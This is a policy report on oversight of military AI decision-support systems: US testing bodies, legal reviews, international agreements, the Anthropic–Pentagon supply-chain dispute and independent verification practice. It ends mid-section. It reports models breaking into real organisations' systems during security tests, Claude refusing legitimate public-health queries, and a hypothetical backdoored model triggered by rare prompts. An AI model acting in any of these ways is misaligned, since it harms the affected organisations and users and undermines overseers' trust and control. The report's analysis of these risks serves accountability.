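Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge weapons the services wanted to buy. By law, the President must choose the Director for fitness alone, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, has a right to see any Department of Defense records the work requires, and sends Congress an annual report. A major weapons programme can't go beyond low-rate production, a small first batch, until operational testing is complete and the Director has reported on it. The Director has no veto, so the Secretary can go ahead with a weapon that did badly, but Congress will know about the results.

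Directive 3000.09 also requires the Director to set standards for realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and for the data that programmes collect after fielding them. But the Director approves test plans only for major programmes and others on an oversight list, so a system can be in wide use without the office ever examining it.

The production rule also suits software badly, because a programme office can give one finished application to 100,000 people, whereas an army can't do much with the first ten tanks from a factory. Congress has also created a faster route for buying software, and programmes that use it don't count as major programmes unless the Secretary decides they should.

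On 28 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said the office duplicated other work and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. He could not change the statute, so the Director still has the same legal duties, with about half the staff.

Statutory duties matter more now that a Pentagon board can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The board could presumably waive a test that only a directive or manual requires, but it can't waive the Director's statutory right to see records.

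Each of the services also has its own operational test agency, which runs most of the trials, and Congress may soon create another. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The House has no matching provision, so section 917 may not become law. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for a similar command anyway, and he hopes to have it by October 2027.

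A command that uses drones every day would know how to test them realistically. But its commander would be asking Congress for money to buy drones while the command's own testers decided whether the drones worked. Congress passed the 1983 law to prevent that conflict of interest.

### The office that promotes AI and oversees it

The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, can examine AI whether or not it is in a weapon. The Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

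The CDAO also has to get AI into use quickly. Its officials told GAO that the job of its Responsible AI Division was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and by removing policy barriers. Rigorous testing helps adoption when a good result persuades wary officers to use a good system, but when a system tests badly, the division has to choose between rigor and speed. The CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

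Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April the Department had still not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council in which different parts of the Pentagon discuss the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during the gap. The council still has no charter setting how often it should meet.

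GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including software that identifies targets and software for tactical decisions. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six principles, or "tenets", that the Pentagon issued in 2021. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of several hundred is a small sample. Even so, if a system can change after deployment, the official in charge ought to know who will monitor it.

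Officials who ignore the tenets go against a strong hint from the leadership, but they don't break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction".

### Checking after the strike

The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO can examine records and publish what they find, but neither can stop a system. The inspector general works inside the Department under a law meant to protect the office's independence. That law did not keep President Trump from dismissing the inspector general in January 2025. GAO works for Congress and is further from the chain of command.

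In May 2026 the inspector general reported on the Department's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that specialists had left or moved to other jobs, a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which is supposed to be its hub for analysis and training on civilian harm. The centre can't determine whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate if it lacks enough staff or data.

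Congress has the strongest powers of any outside checker, because it can change the law, withhold money and summon officials. So far it has mostly asked for information, and often only about weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither requirement clearly covers software that recommends targets to a person. The act for 2026 is more useful here, because it orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models.

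Another provision, section 1057, requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year, but not to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Military Times reports that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA asked the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, to add this requirement. It would be a good change and an easy one to make, but an officer filling in the form would need to know what counts as a contribution. People still disagree, for example, about whether Maven played any part in the mistake at Minab.

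Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, asked to what extent the Pentagon is collecting data on thousands of strikes and verifying that they hit the right targets. Without those data, Congress has to rely on leaks. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March 2026 to ask whether Maven had helped to select the school, but the best public answer so far has come from reporters.

### Britain, Australia and China

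In Britain, JSP 936, a directive that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support systems, whether or not they count as weapons. It applies from the first plans for a system until its retirement. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that part follows the directive. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it.

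The British approach avoids the American argument about whether Maven is a weapon. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because the responsible officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system. The ministry doesn't routinely publish the assessments, so an outsider can read the rules without learning whether anyone has ever refused a system under them. No civilian regulator in Britain provides an independent check, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use.

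Australia set out a "system of control" for autonomous weapons in a 2019 paper for talks in Geneva. It describes successive checks that begin with legal review and testing, continue with operator training and limits set for the mission, and end with an evaluation after the attack. The paper explains how each check is supposed to catch what an earlier one missed. But like the American directive, it is limited by its focus on weapons, and it describes a process without giving results.

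China has published principles but no detailed rules that outsiders can compare with these. In a 2021 position paper, it called for people to keep control of military AI. It has also said at the Geneva talks that it favours a ban on certain autonomous weapons. But in 2018 it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. Almost nothing is public about who in the Chinese armed forces tests a decision-support system or who could refuse it. There may be strict internal checks, since the Communist Party has reasons to want firm control over the armed forces, but outsiders cannot verify them.

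### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a check before use. A state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

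Each state carries out its own reviews. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to share the results. Many defence ministry reviewers are conscientious and expert, but outsiders have to take this on trust.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs a review. On a narrow view, a means of warfare is something that does damage, and a method is a way of using it, such as a siege. Software that shows a commander where the enemy might be does no damage, and a rule requiring review of everything that informs an attack would also cover weather forecasts. On a broader view, the test is how the software changes the fighting. A force that lets a program select the people on its target list, and strikes far more people as a result, has adopted a new method of warfare. Human Rights Watch takes this view when it describes the use of AI to speed up attacks as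 an "AI-enabled method of warfare".

The comparison with weather forecasts is fair for some of Maven's functions, such as showing where friendly units are. It is much less convincing for a system that marks particular people or buildings as targets, which a forecast doesn't do. States could reasonably review any software that affects what a force attacks.

Even if that argument succeeded, legal review would leave a good deal unchecked. A reviewer asks whether the law would forbid the use of a system. Software that compares intelligence records would probably pass, and a reviewer in 2025 would have had no particular reason to open the file on one building in Minab. The review also comes before use, so it can go out of date when a supplier replaces the model. Lawyers depend on testers too, and Human Rights Watch points out that if testing can't keep up with the adoption of AI, neither legal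 reviews nor commanders' decisions rest on adequate information.

Reviewers may also have very little time. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. Haste is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, and the memo covers only counter-drone equipment. If the Pentagon treated targeting software in the same way, whether it was classified as a weapon would largely determine how closely it was reviewed.

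### The duties of those who attack

The duty to take precautions applies whatever the software is called. Under Article 57 of the same protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Much of this is also customary law, so it binds the United States. The commander in the bridge case therefore has a legal duty to check whether the village is empty, as far as she feasibly can, and to call off the strike if it turns out to be full.

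What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the fighting and the available equipment. AI could make this duty stricter. If Maven can compare a military record with a business directory in a few seconds, a staff that doesn't run the comparison will find it hard to argue that it wasn't feasible. Human Rights Watch fears the opposite, that the standard of protection will gradually fall as armed forces come to accept a probability on a screen in place of human judgement. Both could happen, even within the same army.

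Human Rights Watch also argues that these duties assume an attacker can foresee how a system will perform. An attacker who can't anticipate a system's effects can't limit them, and so can't lawfully use it against people or buildings. This is a strong argument against a system that nobody has tested in the conditions where it will be used. Taken strictly, though, it would also rule out relying on a tired human analyst, whose actions no commander can fully foresee. The law requires commanders to act as a reasonable commander would with the information available at the time, and a reasonable commander would want to know how often the system is wrong.

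Command responsibility applies after the event, making superiors criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. The threat of prosecution should encourage commanders to supervise their staff. The doctrine is hard to apply to software, because a decision agent isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If an officer honestly believes a false recommendation and approves a strike, there may be no war crime for a superior to answer for, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it. A commander who ignored repeated warnings that a system was marking civilians as targets would be in a much weaker legal position.

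The state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces even if no individual is guilty, but someone still has to establish what happened. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the Lantos commission that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how some complex AI systems produced a recommendation, Military Times reports.

### What governments have agreed

The duties just described already bind states. The international meetings on military AI since 2023 have produced declarations, which do not.

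The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/58 led to "informal exchanges" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Delegates, academics and campaigners discussed military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but did not negotiate a treaty. Besides calling for a moratorium, Human Rights Watch asked states to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, audits and investigations after attacks. States that oppose a moratorium could still agree to common practices, which would give weapons reviewers in different countries a way to compare their work.

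A separate group of government experts in Geneva has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for almost a decade, under a convention on conventional weapons. Its draft, known as the "rolling text", could become a binding agreement for the states that accept it. The draft lists measures to put human judgement and control into practice, and Bode reads them as an attempt to keep human control from existing in name only. She considers decision-support systems perhaps the best illustration of that danger. But the group is discussing weapons that engage targets without a person, so an agreement probably wouldn't cover decision-support systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states haven't agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

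The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a wider subject and produce looser commitments, and support has shrunk as the texts have become more detailed. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, supported a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

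The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so its scope is broader than that of Directive 3000.09. However, it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations use the word "responsibility" vaguely and so risk obscuring states' existing obligations under international law. Supporters can reply that a shared list of good practices is better than nothing while the large powers refuse a treaty, and that national rules often begin this way.

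Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Britain also says existing law is adequate for autonomous weapons, but it supports the REAIM texts and publishes more of its own rules than Russia does. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. It has not asked for a ban on decision-support systems. It argues that these systems should help people make the judgements the law requires, and that people must still make those judgements themselves.

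### Who passes the four tests?

A checker who works for the programme has reasons to be lenient, and one without access to the system can judge only what others choose to show. A checker who can't stop a system depends on somebody else to act. If nothing is published, the public can't tell whether the checking happens. The table lists the people and bodies that might check a decision-support system now, and which of these four tests each one passes. None of them routinely passes all four. Congress could come closest if it used its powers and hired people who could understand the test data.

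| Checker | Independent of the programme? | Access to the system? | Power to stop it? | Public reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander and legal adviser | No, they rely on it | To its output, and sometimes its sources | Yes, for a particular attack | No |
| Service test agency | Partly; it belongs to the service that wants the system | Yes | No, though bad results may cause a delay | Seldom |
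| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Yes, by law | Yes, for programmes under its oversight | No veto; major weapons must wait for its report | Yes, without the secret parts |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Mostly, but they answer to the Secretary | Through the evidence submitted to them | Yes, but only for autonomous weapons | No |
| CDAO | No, it also promotes AI | Partly | Little; much of its guidance is advice | Little |
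| Pentagon inspector general | Yes, by law | To records and staff | No | Often |
| GAO | Yes | To records and staff | No | Yes |
| Congress | Yes | When it asks, and sometimes not then | Yes, through laws and money | In part |
| British Responsible AI Senior Officer | No, part of the same organisation | Yes | Can refer serious risks to more senior people | No |
| Weapons reviewer | Partly; usually in the same ministry | To what the programme supplies | Yes, if use would be unlawful, but the software may never get a review | Seldom |
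| UN and REAIM meetings | Yes | No | No | Yes |

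## Can the company that supplies the model check it?

The people and bodies that now check decision-support systems did not train the models inside them. The company that trained a model can tell an assessor what data went into it, what behaviour the trainers rewarded, and which tasks the model failed in the company's own tests. Its engineers can also examine the model's internal workings, while outsiders often see only its answers. But the company may no longer be able to observe the model once it runs on a secret network, where its errors could kill people.

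Two kinds of company supply these systems. A *model developer*, such as Anthropic, trains a general-purpose model. An *integrator*, such as Palantir, connects models to military data, maps and weapons lists, and designs what the officer sees. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War revealed an unusual amount about what each side can see.

### What the developer can see

The fullest account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its technical facts come from an Anthropic executive's declaration, which the government did not rebut and partly relied on.

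The Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. After Anthropic delivers the model to the Department or a main contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores, and the software can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on use are therefore only promises in a contract. The company can't enforce them or directly check whether the Department keeps them.

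The model doesn't change while it is in use, although an agent built on it may change as its memory fills up. To improve the model, Anthropic has to train a new one. Cloud companies and the Department then test the new model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

This arrangement stops the developer from checking its own model, but it also separates the people who know how the model tends to fail from the people who know what the military asks of it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. A similar fix could be harder on a secret network, where an analyst may not be allowed to show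 Anthropic the question that went wrong.

### What the integrator can see

In the bridge case, the developer might know that its model tends to present old information as current. The integrator decided whether the model receives the date of the evacuation report, and whether the commander has to open two more screens to see it. Only the brigade can find out whether the families have come home. An investigator would need information from all three to explain the error.

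Integrators can also fix things that developers can't. For example, the changes to Maven after the Minab strike depended on access to the targeting data. However, an integrator sells the finished system, so it has a commercial reason to blame the model or the data when something goes wrong. Palantir's statement that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven may be correct under its contract. But if the developer answers only for the model and the integrator only for the software around it, neither has to show that the whole system works.

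### The two limits that Anthropic wanted

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil service and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He said the proposed limits came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave". On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department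 move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

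Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment behind the designation. He said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and claimed that it wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

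Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive had raised the issue with a software vendor that supported the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, had moral or legal objections, or was worried about something else.

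Michael was a poor choice to assess Anthropic, because he was negotiating the contract at the time and the Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He replied that a reorganisation had given the job to his office.

### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the California court ruled that one designation was unlawful. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the judge found no reason to think Anthropic would do that. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only grounds for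 the designation.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation by "any person" and, as the majority read it, doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a kind of manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The majority also cited past refusals, though Anthropic had since resolved them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this law as requiring malicious intent too.

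The exclusion remains in force for Pentagon contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications". This second claim is hard to reconcile with the California court's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute, or with RedState's report that Anthropic allows weapons development.

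### Could testing settle the Department's fears?

One fear is that Claude will refuse a lawful request during an operation. Testers can measure this like any other failure. If Claude refused none of 3,000 varied, realistic requests, that would be good evidence that it refuses fewer than about 1 in 1,000.

The other fear, a secretly altered model, is much harder to test for. Suppose somebody trained a model to give bad advice only when a prompt contains a feature found in 1 in 100,000 prompts. The chance that 3,000 random test prompts would include that feature even once is:

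**1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 percent**

Testers who search for hidden behaviour should do better than this, but they can't be sure of finding it, so the Department has a real problem. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of the models that replace Claude. Excluding one supplier doesn't tell the Department how the others trained theirs. To find out, it would need somebody it trusts to examine their training records and the controls on who can alter a model.

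### Who should set the conditions of use?

Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. According to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued for the government in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the President and the Department. There is also a practical argument that if five suppliers each have their own list of forbidden uses, a commander may not know which plans the software will support. A commander facing incoming missiles has no time to ask a company for an exception. The supplier also knows less than the commander about the target, the enemy and the alternatives.

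These are good reasons to deny a supplier any say over a particular strike, but they don't show that it must sell its product for every lawful use. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry tanks should say so, even if driving a tank across it would be legal. Amodei's argument about reliability is similar. It would be stronger with test results, but the court's account of his emails gives no error rates. His argument about surveillance is partly a view about what the law ought to be. A company is entitled to hold that view and turn down the work, but Congress and the courts have a better claim to decide the question for the country.

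Both courts' rulings leave the Department free to buy from another company, so it doesn't need to punish a supplier for refusing. The case for compelling a supplier would be stronger if only one company could provide something essential, but Hegseth said he had many others to choose from.

He also said that those companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Their models may be more reliable, or the companies may have tested less or kept quiet. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on suppliers to check their models. A developer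 that finds its model misreads satellite images in fog may hesitate to advise against using it in those conditions if the customer might treat the advice as a threat.

The dispute was also about conditions that nobody outside the Department could verify. Anthropic wanted limits it couldn't monitor, and the Department offered to obey the law on networks no outsider could inspect.

Neither limit would have restricted decision-support systems much, because an officer still approves each strike. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that Claude supported US operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. If officers control the strikes in name only, the developer has no way to find out.

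### When developers' own tests failed

Developers' own testing has also gone wrong. In July 2026 it emerged that models undergoing security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These companies employ some of the world's most experienced AI testers, yet they misjudged the boundaries of their own tests.

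Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI case. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood studies how to keep them under control. Both published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and assessed what the agents were trying to achieve. Both tasks require detailed records, so METR must have had much more access than an ordinary customer has.

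This is a useful but limited precedent for investigating a military failure. The investigation was brief, came after the damage, and covered one incident at one company. The outsiders presumably depended on OpenAI for most of the records. Their task was also easier than investigating a targeting system would be, because the victim had noticed the attack and reported it publicly, whereas a wrong target may stay in a secret file.

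### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see training records, failed tests and changes to a model before its release. That could ease the Department's fear of a secretly altered version, because someone independent of the company could confirm how its staff had trained the model.

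But an evaluator inside Anthropic would see no more of a classified network than Anthropic does, so the pledges don't cover military deployments unless the Department also gives the evaluators access. The pledges come from developers, so they also don't cover the integrator's data connections, rankings and screens.

The White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and not legally enforceable, has the same gap. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, which had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check whether a company reports failures honestly and controls who can alter its models. But the reported terms concern how the companies govern themselves, and the auditor has no automatic right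 to examine how an army uses a company's product.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton's post gives him a much better chance of seeing secret systems than a commercial auditor has. But he serves the president whose forces use them, so his oversight would not be independent of the government.

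### What a supplier should hand over

A ministry can require evidence as a condition of buying, without giving the supplier a say in operations. The developer and the integrator hold different parts of that evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures, with the cases that caused them | Developer, and the integrator for the whole system | Look for the same failures in military tasks |
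| What the trainers rewarded, and what they taught the model to refuse | Developer | Predict refusals, and judge whether an agent and its machine evaluator share weaknesses |
| A record of who can alter the model, and how | Developer | Investigate the risk of secret changes |
| Hidden instructions, data sources and the weights used in rankings | Integrator | Find out how the software narrows the choices |
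| Notice of every change to the model or the software around it | Both | Decide which tests to repeat |
| Logs that allow someone to replay a recommendation | Integrator and armed force | Find the source of an error |

Suppliers will object that this would expose trade secrets. An enemy who obtained the list of known failures could also use it to fool the system. Both concerns are reasons to restrict the evidence to assessors with security clearance, but not to withhold it from everyone who could check the supplier's claims.

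A supplier should be free to say that its model is unsuitable for a task and to refuse to sell it for that task. But it should not be the only judge of whether a system is fit for use, because that depends on the military's data and staff, which the supplier may never see, and because the supplier profits from a favourable answer. It should not decide alone how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, because people who answer to the public should make that decision. Nor should it decide alone whether a change is too small to need a retest, or whether one of its own failures needs an outside investigation.

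Armies also have to tell the developer about faults they find in the model. If a brigade's software wrongly labels a village as empty, the staff could give the developer an invented case that triggers the same fault, without revealing the village or the operation. Otherwise the developer may keep selling armies a model with that fault.

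## What would an independent assessment require?

An independent assessor would not share the supplier's interest in a favourable verdict, but people use "independent" to describe anyone from a foreign auditor to a colleague in the same office. Engineers who check spacecraft and submarine software have had to use the term more precisely.

### Three kinds of independence

Their definition comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems, software and hardware that IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, keeps up to date. NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists its three parts, which are technical, managerial and financial independence. (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation. Verification asks whether engineers built the product correctly, and validation asks whether they built the right product.)

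National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of the Space Shuttle's software, explains what each part requires. For *technical* independence, the assessors must not have worked on the system, must form their own view of the problem, and should use their own tools. If they have to share the developer's simulator, they should test that too, because errors in the simulator could hide errors in the software. An assessor who checked the system's output against the Pentagon's own records would have counted the school in Minab as a correctly identified military base.

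*Managerial* independence means an outside organisation decides what to test, how, when, and which problems to pursue. The review adds that this organisation should report its findings to the developers and senior managers at the same time, so that nobody can soften them first. *Financial* independence means the programme doesn't control the assessor's budget, so it can't cut off funding for an unwelcome test.

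The review describes four common arrangements, which differ in how much of this independence they keep.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that isn't developing the system | All three kinds |
| Modified | A separate company, directed and paid by the office that also manages development | Some technical and managerial |
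| Internal | A team in the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
| Embedded | A team working beside the developers, under the same managers | Only the team's own integrity |

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would come from outside the companies. The evaluators' independence would depend on who pays them and who chooses what they examine.

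US Air Force officials told the reviewers that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked, and that developers took more care when a capable team was watching. But the farther a team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived. If a finding takes three months to reach the developers, they may have already replaced the model it describes.

### What independence leaves out

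To be useful, an assessor that is independent in all three ways also needs *access* and *competence*. It needs access to the complete system, including its data sources, hidden instructions and logs, and to the officers who will use it. To be competent, it needs people who can plan a strike, read satellite images and test software by attacking it, as well as people who understand AI.

It also needs the *power to delay or stop*. The fielding authority should still make the final decision, but the assessor should be able to hold a system back until that authority has read the findings and signed for them. Finally, it needs a *duty to report outside the chain of command*. A duty protects staff better than a right does, because an officer who has to report a fault can't easily be accused of choosing disloyalty.

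Space agencies, banks and aircraft makers have tried different combinations of these requirements.

### NASA pays for an outside view

NASA set up its independent verification programme after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two years later the National Research Council learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified it, and recommended that people outside the Shuttle programme do the verification. This history comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014).

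NASA's safety office took charge of the agency's independent project checks. Most of the money for them comes from a central directorate, though projects can also pay for services directly. The head of the safety office can require more projects to have an independent check, and must approve any reduction in a check's scope.

NASA's experience supports bringing in new analysts. NASA reports that new analysts with new tools found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This also means that years of earlier checks had missed those problems.

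NASA's programme for independent checks has been short of money. For the 2014 fiscal year, NASA identified 17 projects as risky enough to need an independent check but could pay for only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way, and the inspector general found that NASA's rules did not require them to record why they had accepted it. The programme spent a third of its money in 2013 on facilities and running costs, and in 2010 it paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building that NASA did not own.

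In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the budget of NASA's IV&V programme from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, according to The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025). West Virginia's members of Congress opposed the cut. Financial independence can protect an assessor from the project it is examining, but the people who fund both can still cut the assessor's budget.

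### Banks challenge their own models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* said that effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence.

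Validators could work for the bank, but generally should not have built the model or had a stake in the result. They needed explicit authority to challenge the model's developers and escalate their findings. If they found significant faults, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or tightly limit its use, until the faults were fixed. The bank also had to review every model at least once a year. A record of models changed because of validators' work was one sign that they had real influence, and it is a better test than their job titles.

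The guidance warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because they are less likely to question a result that suits them. The same could happen in a headquarters, where a commander under pressure to produce targets has more reason to question a low score for a promising target than a high one.

In April 2026 US regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps effective challenge, which it says requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. But it drops the yearly minimum and lets the timing of validation depend on the model. It also states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices.

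The new guidance on banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use these systems. An army can therefore borrow the banks' principles for challenging a model, but the guidance doesn't yet offer a settled method for checking an AI agent.

### Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

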